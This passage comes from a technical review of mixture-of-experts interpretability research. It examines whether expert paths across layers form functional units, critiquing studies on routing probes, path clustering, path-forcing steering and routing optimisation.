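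The effect must also be reasonably stable as the rest of the model varies. One way to measure this is to replace the expert on many texts that call for its supposed job, holding later routing fixed, and divide the absolute value of the average effect by the average of the absolute values. If the expert's contributions to the right answer on four texts are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio is 1. If they are 0.5, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.5, the contributions nearly cancel and the ratio is 0.1, even though their average size is still 0.5. In the second case, whether the expert helps or harms depends on what the later layers do with its output, so the job belongs to the expert and those layers together.

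A ratio near 1 would support the expert's description, even if rerouting often masked the effect in ordinary use. Lower ratios have no natural cut-off, so attention heads and SAE features with accepted descriptions should be given the same test for comparison. If experts scored about as high, their dependence on other parts of the model would be no special reason to reject them as functional units. If experts scored close to zero while heads and features scored high, the claim that single experts have functions would fail.

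The same measurement with free routing would detect experts whose function is to cause other experts to be selected, as expert 9 may do in OLMoE. Such an expert might have a weak direct effect but a consistent effect through rerouting. Xu and colleagues' experiments already include both conditions, so a new study would mainly need to choose experts with a proposed function and texts where that function should matter.

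## Do paths across layers group tokens better than single experts do?

An expert that processes unrelated kinds of text might still be part of a larger unit with one clear function. Ye and colleagues argue that this unit is the expert path, the sequence of experts that process a token across layers. A made-up model with two layers, two experts per layer and four kinds of text illustrates the idea.

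| | Expert C (layer 2) | Expert D (layer 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A (layer 1) | injuries | diodes |
| Expert B (layer 1) | herbs | compiler instructions |

Every expert here handles two unrelated subjects, but every path handles only one, so paths can be monosemantic even when the experts in them are polysemantic. This fits Lasy and colleagues' view that each expert takes a collection of unrelated fine-grained features. Herbst and colleagues would reject the premise that experts mix unrelated subjects, because they find that single experts already have narrow tasks.

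Even in this tidy model, the path might be only a label. Expert A could process text about injuries exactly as it processes text about diodes, and C could process text about injuries exactly as it processes text about herbs. We could then identify the subject from both choices, but the pair would add nothing for injuries beyond what A and C each do for other subjects.

### What a path records

Ye and colleagues define a token's path as the sequence of experts with the highest router score in each of several consecutive layers. Two tokens share a path only if their top experts match in every one of these layers. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* but include all of a model's layers.

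This definition leaves out most of the experts that run. It keeps one of the four active experts per layer in gpt-oss-20b and one of eight in Qwen3-30B-A3B. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026), a study that forces tokens onto chosen paths, reports that the top expert in Qwen3 usually has a gate weight of about 0.42. The other seven therefore have more than half of the weight, and two tokens can share a path while having none of those seven in common.

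Conversely, two tokens can have different paths even when a layer processes them almost identically. Suppose the layer runs the same four experts on both tokens, with gate weights of 0.31, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.20 on the first and 0.29, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.20 on the second. The paths differ because the top two experts have swapped places.

Such differences accumulate with depth. If two similar tokens have the same top expert 90% of the time in each layer, and the layers are independent, they share the same path 39% of the time over nine layers (0.9⁹) and 0.6% of the time over 48 layers.

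### What the router can and can't read

Ye and colleagues explain paths by splitting the hidden state into two parts. The router's scores, *s* = *Rh*, depend only on the directions in *h* that the rows of *R* span, known as the row space of *R*. Any hidden state is the sum of a part inside this space and a part at right angles to it:

*h* = *h*(visible) + *h*(blind)

To calculate the parts, they factor the router's matrix by singular value decomposition, *R* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. The columns of *V* are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that together span the row space. This means that *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix, and the two parts are

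*h*(visible) = *VV*ᵀ*h*

*h*(blind) = *h* − *VV*ᵀ*h*

The blind part adds nothing to any score, because

*Rh*(blind) = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ*h* − *U*Σ(*V*ᵀ*V*)*V*ᵀ*h* = 0

For example, take a router with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and the hidden state (2, 1, 5). The scores are 3 and 5. The visible part is (1.5, 1.5, 5), which gives the same scores, and the blind part is (0.5, −0.5, 0), which gives scores of 0 and 0. This router's scores depend on the sum of the first two numbers but not on their difference.

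Ye and colleagues call the visible part the control signal and the blind part the content. The algebra is exact, but it doesn't fully support these names. The second proposition of Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick implies that the visible part can include a direction that adds the same amount to every score and so controls nothing. The visible part is also content, because the selected experts compute with it.

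The parts also differ greatly in size. The visible part covers at most 32 of 2,880 directions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3. A larger part usually contains more information about almost anything, which complicates most comparisons between the parts.

### Does control pass from layer to layer?

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models using about 2 million tokens of web text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the top expert in the current layer and in the next one. The approximate accuracies were as follows.

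| Part the probe reads | Current layer's top expert | Next layer's top expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | 99% | 35% |
| Blind | 67% | 65% |

They conclude that the control signal at one layer is nearly irrelevant at the next, and that experts turn the content at one layer into the control signal for the next. But 35% accuracy is too high to call the signal nearly irrelevant. The models have 32 to 128 experts per layer, so guessing evenly among them would be right about 3% of the time at best.

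The blind part's results are a bigger problem for the argument. This part by construction can't influence the current layer's choice, yet a probe can predict that choice from it 67% of the time. Presumably the two parts are correlated, so a token from a computer program looks like code in both. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the part it reads influences the choice, and that includes the 65% for the next layer.

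Ye and colleagues also say that control "rotates" while content accumulates. They compared each part with its counterpart in the next layer by cosine similarity. The blind part's similarity settled between 0.75 and 0.90, and the visible part's was much lower. A simple calculation shows that this could happen even if the experts did nothing. Suppose the hidden state stays exactly the same between two layers, whose routers read unrelated sets of 128 directions out of 2,048. The expected similarities are then roughly

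visible: 128/2,048 = 0.06

blind: 1 − 128/2,048 = 0.94

Two routers that read different slices of an unchanged vector would therefore produce the same contrast. Real routers are related, so the right baseline for the visible part is probably higher than 0.06. Passing one layer's hidden states to both routers could measure that baseline.

Real routers overlap partly because they put more weight on the hidden-state dimensions with the largest values. Across models and layers, the correlation between a dimension's average size and the size of its router weights was about 0.6. In the layers listed, probes that read only the largest 2% of dimensions predicted the top expert with 31% to 78% accuracy, compared with 1% to 6% for probes that read a random 2%.

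This is the only random baseline in the study, and its accuracy is surprisingly low. In OLMoE, the random probe uses about 40 numbers from a vector rich in information about the token, so it should easily beat chance. The low accuracy may be because this probe usually penalises large weights, which makes inputs with small values hard to use. The test might then partly measure how large the values in these dimensions are, rather than how much information they carry about routing.

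Finally, Ye and colleagues measured how much information each part contains about a token's language, identity and position in the text. In every model, the blind part contained more, especially in the middle layers. They conclude that routing bypasses these surface features. To support this, they would need to compare the visible part with the same number of random directions, since a random 32 of the 2,880 directions would also contain less information about language than the other 2,848.

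### Three uses of a colon

Ye and colleagues had language models write texts in which the colon, a single token, marked a type in computer code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. They then plotted 500 of the token's paths through the 48 layers of Qwen3, and the paths differed visibly between the three uses.

This is good evidence that routing depends on context, since the token is identical in all three cases. It is weaker evidence that paths group tokens better than single experts do. When Athmaram and colleagues repeated the comparison, the three uses went to different experts in 26 of the 32 layers they examined, so in most of these layers a single expert choice already indicates something about how the text uses the colon.

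The plots also contain only colons. A path that carries all the time separators might carry many other tokens, so the plots can't show that it has a single meaning. The colon's uses also differ in both function and kind of text, since one comes from code and another often comes from schedules or computer logs. Comparing the colon in a Python type annotation with the colon in a Python dictionary would keep the kind of text the same and vary only the function.

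### Tokens that share a path

Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b. They recorded each token's top expert in layers 8 to 16 and grouped tokens that matched in all nine layers.

The groups that Ye and colleagues show are coherent and contain words from more than one language. One contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese word for blood lipids. A third contains the brand names Adidas, McDonald and Lenovo, the last in Chinese. They say that thousands of other groups are similarly coherent.

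Nine layers of 32 experts allow 32⁹ paths, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, which is 3.5 million for every token in the sample. If each token's path were picked uniformly at random, we would expect only one or two pairs of tokens in the whole sample to share a path. Many groups of tokens do share paths, so routing is highly structured across layers.

The coherence of path groups is harder to interpret, because small groups are more likely than large ones to be coherent by chance. An average expert is the top choice for 312,500 of the 10 million tokens in its layer. Adding a second layer can divide these into 32 smaller groups, and each further layer can divide them again. If a text contains two kinds of word in equal numbers, a random group of ten words will be all one kind about 0.2% of the time, while a random pair will be half the time. A comparison between paths and single experts therefore has to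 account for group size.

There is also reason to expect these small groups to be meaningful whatever the experts do. Locality-sensitive hashing, a standard method for finding similar items in a large collection, compares each item's vector with several random directions and labels the item with the closest one. It repeats this with new random directions and groups the items whose labels all match. These items are usually similar, even though the directions have no meaning. Paths group tokens in much the same way, with the routers' rows as the directions. Tokens that share a path over nine layers should therefore have similar hidden states, and probably related meanings, even if all the experts in each layer were identical.

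Single experts group tokens across languages too. Without using paths, Bandarkar and colleagues found that different languages share many experts in the middle layers. They also found that a model does better in languages whose tokens it routes more like English tokens in those layers.

### What the clustering test compares

Ye and colleagues ran one test comparing ways of grouping tokens. In each of the nine layers, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters by the visible part of the hidden state, by the blind part and by the whole state. For each version, they grouped the tokens whose cluster assignments matched in all nine layers and took 100 of these groups. After an automated scorer rejected the groups it couldn't interpret, they counted the distinct tokens in samples of ten from the rest.

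| Basis for clusters | Groups that passed the screen | Distinct tokens in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Whole hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |
| Blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |

All three kinds of group passed the screen about equally often, although the abstract describes the visible groups as "substantially more monosemantic" than those from the whole hidden state. Groups from the blind part mostly repeated one token, while groups from the visible part brought different words together. That difference is still interesting, because it is harder to form a coherent group from sugar, fat and cholesterol than from copies of "sugar".

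This structure may not come from the router. The blind part of gpt-oss-20b has at least 2,848 directions, enough to distinguish most words, and the visible part has at most 32. Any 32 directions might blur differences between individual words while preserving broader similarities of meaning. Repeating the test with 32 random directions would show whether the router's directions are special, but Ye and colleagues report no such control.

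They also report no comparison of the path groups with random partitions of the hidden states or with groups based on single experts. We could create random partitions by replacing the nine routers with random matrices of the same size. To create single-expert groups, we could take the tokens that share a top expert in one layer and cluster them by their hidden states in that layer until the groups were as small as the path groups. If these groups were just as coherent and varied as the path groups, following tokens through nine layers would have added nothing. If the path groups were clearly better, that would be evidence that the sequence of experts matters for grouping.

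A good unit should also collect most of the tokens that belong together, and exact paths may fail to do this. Athmaram and colleagues traced words about religion through Qwen3. On average, 47% of them had the same top expert in a given layer, compared with 19% of general words, so related words do share experts. But if the layers were independent, only 0.47⁹, or about 0.1%, of the religious words would go to the most common expert in each of nine layers. The layers are surely correlated, so the real share must be higher, but most words about religion could still be spread over many paths.

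The pattern also varies between models. Athmaram and colleagues built a path for each of six concepts from the experts that most often processed its words. Each concept had its own path in the two models that run eight experts per layer, but several concepts shared a path in the models that run four and six. Those models differ in other ways, and gpt-oss-20b, which runs four, wasn't among them, so the number of active experts may not be the cause.

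### What routing reveals about the text

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) studied paths before Ye and colleagues did. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, they tried to predict a token's part of speech from its experts in all layers. They used six models and about 116,000 tokens of English text, and trained a small neural network on two thirds of the tokens.

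Accuracy on the remaining tokens was between 75% and 89% when the network received every selected expert. With only the top expert in each layer, it was between 72% and 88%, and no model lost more than three points. The top-1 path therefore keeps nearly all of the useful information about broad grammatical categories, despite omitting most of the experts.

Always guessing a word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time, more often than predictions from any of the paths. The network wasn't given the word, so Antoine and colleagues consider its performance impressive. But the same words could appear in both the training and the test tokens, so it could have learned to recognise common words from their paths. Testing it on words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, would show whether paths contain grammatical information beyond the word's identity. A better encoding of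 the paths might have improved the network's accuracy, because it received the arbitrary expert labels as ordinary numbers, as if expert 7 lay between experts 6 and 8.

A fuller record of routing can be enough to recover most of a text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct text from gpt-oss-20b's routing. For each token, they recorded which four experts ran in each of the 24 layers, but not the experts' scores or order. They trained the decoders on up to 100 million tokens of web text and tested them on 10 million others. A decoder that saw one token's routing at a time identified the exact token 63.1% of the time. A decoder that read the routing of 32 consecutive tokens together identified 91.2% of tokens.

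The second figure is partly due to the predictability of language, since the decoder could use neighbouring words to resolve doubtful cases. The first figure doesn't benefit from this, although the routing itself depends on the preceding text. A score of 63.1% is very high for a vocabulary of 201,088 entries.

The expert choices can easily hold this information. Identifying one entry in the vocabulary takes log₂ 201,088, or 17.6 bits. If all 35,960 possible expert sets were equally common, each layer's choice would carry 15.1 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the actual choices carry 206 bits across all 24 layers when each layer is counted separately. The true total is lower because choices in different layers share some information.

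The complete routing record of gpt-oss-20b reveals most tokens exactly. Since a token's identity is a surface feature, this limits the claim that routing bypasses such features. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, though. Ye and colleagues make their claim mainly about the middle layers and say that surface features return in the first and last layers. Nuriyev and Kulp used all layers and didn't test reconstruction from only some of them.

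Their result also shows only that a decoder can recover the word. The router may not select experts because of the word, and the experts may not do anything specific to it. Similarly, a list of the shops someone visits might reveal where they live, even if they never choose a shop because of where they live.

Together, the studies suggest that the groups depend on how much of the routing we record. Grouping tokens by their top expert in one layer puts many unrelated tokens together. Using the top expert in each of nine layers can group translations of the same word, and the full sets of selected experts in all 24 layers nearly identify the word itself. If the path is the natural unit, we need a reason other than the coherence of the groups to stop at nine layers and one expert per layer.

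### A model built for regular paths

Gu and colleagues designed their model, PathMoE, to shape the paths tokens take. Consecutive layers share a router, so row 5 of the router selects expert 5 in each of them. The experts still have separate weights in every layer. Because hidden states change gradually from layer to layer, a token that goes to expert 5 in one layer will often go to expert 5 in the next.

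The PathMoE experiments used models with 24 layers, 16 experts per layer and 0.9 billion parameters. After expert numbers were matched between layers, a token's top expert had the same number in consecutive layers 85.6% of the time when blocks of four layers shared a router, and 62% of the time with separate routers. Perplexity fell from 12.91 to 12.29 with shared routers, and average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 47.5% to 49.6%. In the comparison behind these figures, the standard model also had a balancing penalty, which PathMoE didn't. Comparing accuracy across all four combinations of router type and penalty separates the two effects.

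| | With balancing penalty | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate routers | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| Router shared by four layers | 48.1% | 49.6% |

Sharing routers helps in both columns, but by 0.6 and 1.6 points rather than 2.1. Gu and colleagues also trained models with 16 billion parameters and 64 experts per layer, all without the penalty. Average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 50.3%, and accuracy improved on 10 of 12 tasks.

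Making paths more regular can make the model worse. With blocks of eight layers, sharing the router gave a perplexity of 12.53. Forcing each token to use the same-numbered experts throughout the block gave 13.34, which is worse than using separate routers. The benefit of sharing may come from training fewer routers, each on more data, rather than from the paths themselves.

Gu and colleagues say that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the roughly 10²⁹ possible paths. They measured this on 7.18 million tokens, which could follow at most 7.18 million paths. With separate routers, the tokens followed 6.26 million different paths, so at least 5.3 million tokens (74%) had a path that no other token shared. With shared routers, the tokens followed 5.11 million paths, and at least 42% had a path to themselves.

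The paper also reports the entropy of the paths, where *b* bits correspond to 2*ᵇ* equally common paths. It was 22.20 bits with separate routers and 21.14 with shared ones, so sharing roughly halved the effective number of paths. But the measured entropy can't exceed 22.78 bits in a sample of this size, even if every token has its own path. The 22.20-bit figure is so close to this limit that it mostly reflects the sample size. The paper separately reports 11% lower entropy with shared routers, but that entropy measures how widely each token's choices are spread over the expert numbers.

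Among the paths common enough to examine, Gu and colleagues found some that mostly handled punctuation, names of people, verbs such as "said" and "explained", or expressions of time. These appeared with both kinds of router. The categories come from lists of words and from spelling patterns such as the ending "-ly", so they don't separate a word's function from its form. For example, a path that always received the token "said" would count as specialised in verbs of speech.

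Two further experiments suggest that the exact path often matters little in PathMoE. In one, training continued with only the paths that were most common after 5,000 of 400,000 steps. Average accuracy was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100, 48.9% with 500 and 48.7% with no restriction. A model trained this way can therefore do without the millions of finer distinctions that unrestricted paths allow, although it had most of its training to adapt to the restriction.

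In the other, Gu and colleagues randomly permuted the experts in each layer of the finished models. Perplexity rose by 5,328% with separate routers but by only 237% with shared ones. They present this as robustness, but it also means that the shared-router model, which has more regular paths, depends less on which experts its tokens visit. We would expect the opposite if regular paths were a sign of stronger functional units.

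They trained another model with fixed random routers. Its perplexity was worse, at 16.14, so learned routing is useful. That model would also be a good control for the claims about meaning. If its paths grouped names and verbs just as neatly, the grouping would come from the hidden states and not from a learned division of work.

### How paths form during training

If paths reflect how a model organises its knowledge, they should change as it learns. In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) tracked routing in ten versions of OLMoE saved during training. They define a "pathway" for a whole text rather than for each token. For each text, they averaged the routing weights over all tokens, ranked the experts in each layer and kept the top ones until these accounted for 70% of the weight. To compare two texts, they counted the changes needed to turn one text's list of experts into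 the other's.

Early in training, most texts had nearly the same pathway. The pathways then grew apart, and later became more alike again within each of four areas, including mathematics and code. This convergence continued after the model's loss on those texts had levelled off. Distances between texts from different areas showed no such steady decline, which suggests that the convergence wasn't simply a general drift in routing. Pathways converged most in the early layers and moved further apart in the last layer. A smaller model trained for the study showed a similar overall pattern.

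They link this to generalisation because models with more similar pathways did better on tests. The correlations were between −0.93 and −0.98, far stronger than for training loss. But these correlations come from at most ten versions of one model, all from a period when its test scores were rising. Any quantity that changes steadily during that period, including the number of training steps, would correlate strongly with the scores.

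A second measure, of how smoothly a text's routing changes from layer to layer, is harder to interpret. The paper defines it so that lower values mean smoother routing, but cites its positive correlation with test scores as evidence that smooth routing helps. Unless the researchers reversed the sign for that comparison, the correlation means that less smooth routing goes with higher scores.

The first measure shows that related texts come to use more similar experts through training, so the similarity isn't just left over from the router's random starting weights. But averaging over a whole text removes the order in which each token visits its experts. Two mathematics texts could use the same experts even if no two of their tokens followed the same path. These results are therefore evidence that related texts share experts, but they don't show whether a single token's path is a functional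 unit.

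## Does changing a path change what the model does?

Tokens with similar hidden states tend to share a path, and they would do so even if all the experts in each layer were identical. If the gate weights also add up to one, the output of such a layer is Σ *g*ᵢ*E*(*h*) = *E*(*h*), which depends only on the hidden state *h*. Moving a token to another path would then not change the model's output.

In a real model, the hidden state influences both the path and the prediction, so coherent groups can't show whether the path itself affects the prediction. To find out, we have to change the path without editing the hidden state directly. Ye and colleagues, who argue that paths are monosemantic, left open how such interventions affect behaviour. Athmaram and colleagues ran the experiment, mainly on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

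### Forcing a token onto a path

To find a concept's path, the researchers first choose example tokens, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" for religion, and record each token's top expert in every layer. The target path consists of the most common top expert at each layer.

This vote can produce a path that no token follows. If three words have top experts (5, 9, 2), (5, 4, 7) and (1, 9, 7) in three layers, the target path is (5, 9, 7).

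To force other tokens onto the path, Athmaram and colleagues add a constant, usually 8, to the target expert's router score in layers 16 to 31 of the model's 48. The router selects the other seven experts as usual. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, adding 8 multiplies the target's weight relative to the others by *e*⁸, or about 3,000. The target's gate weight rises to about 0.96, compared with the usual 0.42 for a top expert. Forcing a path therefore also nearly eliminates the contribution of the other seven experts, which share the remaining 4%.

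The main control is a random path, with one random expert per layer and the same added constant. For concepts, the researchers build the path from Chinese tokens and measure English words, so the path can't succeed just by making the model repeat the tokens it was built from. They also measure a second list of words that they didn't use to build the path.

### From type annotations to digits

Athmaram and colleagues forced colons that mark a type in Python code to follow the path that colons in clock times take through layers 8 to 39, then let the model continue.

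| Path | Share of digits in the output |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 8.7% |
| Clock time | 79.2% |
| Random | 1.8% |

The reported increase is 44-fold over the random path but ninefold over the unchanged model, because the random path itself removed most of the digits. Both increases are large, but the printed examples are strings such as "188108824081", not times of day, so the path seems to promote writing digits more than writing times.

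### From neutral text to religion

The researchers also forced 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", onto the religion path. The probability of English religion words rose to 7.1 times its level on the random path, and to 12.4 times on the second word list. It was also higher on the religion path than on each of 30 other random paths. The money path raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random level, but had no effect on the second list.

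The absolute probabilities are small. Religion words reached 0.83% on the religion path, compared with about 0.12% on the random path. In a related experiment, the unchanged model gave them 0.29%, so the religion path roughly tripled their probability.

Forcing a concept path barely changed what the model wrote. Money words, for example, made up about 1% of the text, no more than with a random path. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits appear in the text because each digit makes another more likely, while concept words don't have this effect. In support of this, forcing only the first token raised the share of digits from 8.5% to 21%, and forcing the first four raised it to 60%.

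Digits clearly reinforce themselves, but this may not explain the difference. The clock-time path gave its target tokens a probability of up to 46%, so the model would often write one immediately. Religion words had a probability of only 0.83% per token, so one would appear in about 15% of 20-token continuations. The push towards the concept may be too weak to produce these words often. The researchers could test their explanation by inserting a religion word into the text and measuring whether more follow.

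Religion and money were also the most successful of nine concepts. Law had a weak effect, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. Neither the distinctiveness nor the frequency of a concept's words predicted its success (both correlations were 0.11).

Religion words may be unusually easy to promote. Compared with a random path, forcing the nature path multiplied the odds of religion words by 5.3, while it lowered the odds of nature words. Forcing the religion path multiplied the odds of religion words by 13.3. The ratio between these two effects, about 2.5, is probably a better estimate than 13.3 of what is specific to religion.

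### Which layers, and how much weight?

The effect comes mainly from the middle of the model. For clock times, forcing the middle layers gave the target tokens a probability of 0.418, compared with 0.076 for early layers and 0.088 for late ones. In the religion test, which forced eight layers at a time, the two middle groups raised religion words to 3.5 and 8.4 times the random level, and the other groups had no effect.

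The effect depends on the gate weights as well as on which expert ranks first in each layer. Adding 6 to the target expert's score was enough to make it the top expert in every forced layer. Adding 8 left the top experts unchanged but raised the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

Athmaram and colleagues forced either the religion experts or random experts to run at set weights, to separate the effect of an expert's identity from the effect of its weight. At a nominal weight of 0.42, which became 0.55 after rescaling, the religion experts raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times its natural level (95% interval 1.4 to 9.8). Random experts didn't raise it at any weight, and neither did the religion experts at a nominal weight of 0.125, which is an equal share among eight experts.

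The full path also beat experts that run equally often, by a factor of 3.7, and experts with outputs of similar length, by a factor of 6.6. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of experts matters. If the experts were interchangeable, the matched experts would have done as well.

The results for other models are much weaker. Forcing the religion path changed the probability of religion words to 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues say that steering has a stronger effect in models whose concept paths are more distinct. But the effect was larger in Qwen1.5-MoE, where only three of the six concepts they compared had their own path, than in OLMoE, where all six did.

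Part of the difference arises because OLMoE doesn't rescale its gate weights to add up to one, so the added constant raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. When the researchers kept the total at its natural level, the clock-time path raised the share of digits from 4% to 28%. But only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time, and religion words were still no more likely than in the unchanged model.

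The researchers conclude that promoting a path causally changes the model's behaviour. Promoting a format path changes the text the model writes, while promoting a concept path mostly changes probabilities. They leave open whether routing plays the same role when the model uses a concept without intervention.

### Removing one expert from a natural path

In a first test of that question, Athmaram and colleagues used 64 new fill-in-the-blank prompts per concept. At one layer, they removed one target expert that the model had selected naturally and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert outside the path.

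For religion, removing the target expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the control did, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. On 42 prompts with controls matched for output length, the extra drop was 0.09 points, and the interval again included zero. The researchers found no reliable selective drop, though a small one is still possible.

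The test for time had a ceiling effect. The model already gave clock-time tokens a probability of 99.98%, or odds of about 5,000 to 1. An intervention that cut those odds to 2,000 to 1 would lower the probability only to 99.95%, so even a substantial effect would be hard to see. Measuring the change in log-odds, or using prompts where the model is less certain, would make the test more sensitive.

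The test also removed only one expert from a path that spans many layers, so finding no drop is weak evidence against the path. Engmann and colleagues found that silencing even seven of the eight active experts in an OLMoE layer barely changed the median loss, so other parts of the model may well compensate for one missing expert.

### Three claims about paths

These results bear on three separate claims:

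- Forcing a path can push the output towards a concept.
- The model needs the path when it uses the concept by itself.
- The path, rather than some of the experts on it, is the unit.

The study supports the claim about forcing, at least for digits, religion and money in Qwen3, but this doesn't imply that the model normally works this way.

To test whether the model depends on a path, researchers would have to remove the whole path. They could take prompts that naturally lead to religion words, record the top experts in the middle layers, and silence them all at once. The control would silence other active experts in the same layers, matched for frequency, gate weight and output length. The model depends on the path for religion if removing it harms predictions about religion much more than the control does, without unusual harm to predictions on other text.

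The closest existing test comes from *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), which finds the experts tied to each answer by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. Switching off these experts made GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B fail the question far more often than switching off random experts. GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. Switching off experts chosen for a different question did only slightly more harm than switching off random ones.

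This is good evidence that the model needs some groups of experts for particular answers, but the experiment doesn't test whether it needs them as a sequence.

An effect from many layers is not enough to show that the path is the unit. Athmaram and colleagues found that forcing the whole middle band raised concept words to 17 to 28 times the random level, while forcing only the few experts shared by a concept's Chinese and English words raised them to 2 to 4 times. They infer that many layers work together, but layers contributing independently would give the same result. If each of 16 layers multiplied the probability by 1.21, all 16 would multiply it by 21, and any five by 2.6.

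The eight-layer results are also consistent with the layer groups contributing independently. Multiplying the effects of the two middle groups gives 3.5 × 8.4 ≈ 29, and the 16-layer path does no better than that. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

A direct test would use two complete paths, P and Q, that religion tokens naturally follow. Researchers could force tokens along P, Q and a hybrid with the first half of P and the second half of Q, keeping the gate weights equal. If the exact sequence matters, the hybrid should do clearly worse than P and Q. If it does as well, the experts contribute separately rather than as a sequence. The target paths in the study still worked, even though they probably resemble such hybrids because they come from a vote at each layer.

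Experts in different layers interact to some extent, partly because replacing one changes which others run later. But Xu and colleagues could identify 69% of the five strongest combinations out of 32 in Qwen3.6, and 77% in Gemma4, by adding up the effects of single replacements. Random guessing would identify 16%.

### Changing routes to improve answers

If the path matters, a better path should give better answers. *C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) adjusts a model's routing separately for each test question.

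1. They search a collection of other questions that the model answered correctly for the three most similar ones.
2. They adjust the routing weights for the test question in ten small steps, each of which lowers the loss on the three similar questions.
3. The model answers the test question with the adjusted weights.

The method changes the routing weights only at the last token, in the last five layers, and for the 20 experts per layer that the router scores highest. This raised average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 69.9% to 79.2% in OLMoE and from 66.4% to 74.4% in DeepSeekMoE. Putting similar solved questions in the prompt, a common alternative, gave 73.7% and 69.5%.

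Li and colleagues also optimised the routing using the correct answer, which raised OLMoE's accuracy to 85.2%. They take this as evidence that the model's normal paths are far from optimal. But tuning almost any adjustable part of a model to the known answer could improve its accuracy, so this figure doesn't show how well a router could do without being given the answer.

They compared different choices of layers in OLMoE. These are averages over the six tests.

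| Layers adjusted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69.9% |
| Last one | 72.1% |
| Last two | 74.6% |
| First five | 77.1% |
| Middle five | 75.3% |
| Last five | 79.2% |
| All 16 | 77.7% |

Adjusting only the last five layers works better than adjusting all 16, so the gain doesn't require optimising the whole path. Adjusting the first five gains more than three quarters as much as adjusting the last five, so the gain isn't confined to a few critical layers either. If the gains from the first, middle and last five layers were additive, they would total 21.7 points, but adjusting all 16 layers gains only 7.8. Adjusting different parts of the path can apparently produce much the same improvement. The result for all 16 may also reflect poor optimisation, because adjusting all the layers could in principle leave the first 11 unchanged and match the result for the last five.

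C3PO needs six to seven times as much computation as an ordinary answer. Its successor, RoMA (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025, *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*), avoids this extra computation by retraining the routers in advance. It trains them on 49,000 examples to help the model answer correctly and to route each question like similar questions that the model got right. The experts don't change. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests.

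| Model | Unchanged | Routers retrained normally | RoMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 67.6% | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 66.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.0% | 75.8% | 79.5% |

The middle column separates the benefit of extra training from the benefit of imitating similar questions. For OLMoE, each accounts for roughly half of the gain. Imitating randomly chosen questions gave only 67.8%, so it matters that the copied routes come from related questions.

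RoMA's gains also seem to build up layer by layer. Retraining a single router in OLMoE added 1.5 to 2.1 points, and retraining the last five added 8.6, about the sum of five single-router gains. Retraining all the routers added 7.5.

The same three researchers developed both methods, and C3PO did less well in an outside test. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on programming, mathematics and general knowledge. Average accuracy rose from 33.6% to 34.3% in OLMoE but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 41.8% to 39.8% in Qwen1.5-MoE. This study used only 100 reference questions per test, whereas the original used thousands, and its tests required longer answers. Given these differences, the result isn't a failed replication, but it shows that C3PO's gains depend on the conditions.

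Su and colleagues' own method adjusts the router scores, without reference questions, so that the model better predicts the text already in its context. It repeats this every 128 tokens. The method raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 2.7 points in the three models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, adjusting only the last five layers, or all layers equally, gave no average gain, while weighting layers by the router's "confidence" raised accuracy from 50.9% to 53.6%.

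They conclude that a few confident layers matter most, but their weighting still adjusts every layer. The weights add up to one, so if the 26 MoE layers had similar confidence, each would be adjusted at about 4% of the normal rate. The improvement could then come from smaller adjustments rather than from choosing the right layers. Their formula is also a doubtful measure of confidence, because it can give similar scores to very different routers. With 64 experts and eight active, a router that gives all experts equal probability scores 4.16, while one that gives its top expert 93% and the next seven 1% each scores 4.04.

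Other work suggests that very local changes can be useful. Yoon and colleagues found better expert sets for some tokens by changing a single layer. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) store improved expert assignments for individual tokens and reuse them in similar cases. They report that this improves on the unchanged model.

These accuracy gains don't show that a path works as a whole, and some may not depend on choosing different experts. After C3PO's adjustment, 71% of the eight experts selected in each optimised layer were already among the router's original eight. Keeping the original experts and optimising only their gate weights would show how much of the improvement requires a new path.

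## Do more experts, or training for separation, make experts better units?

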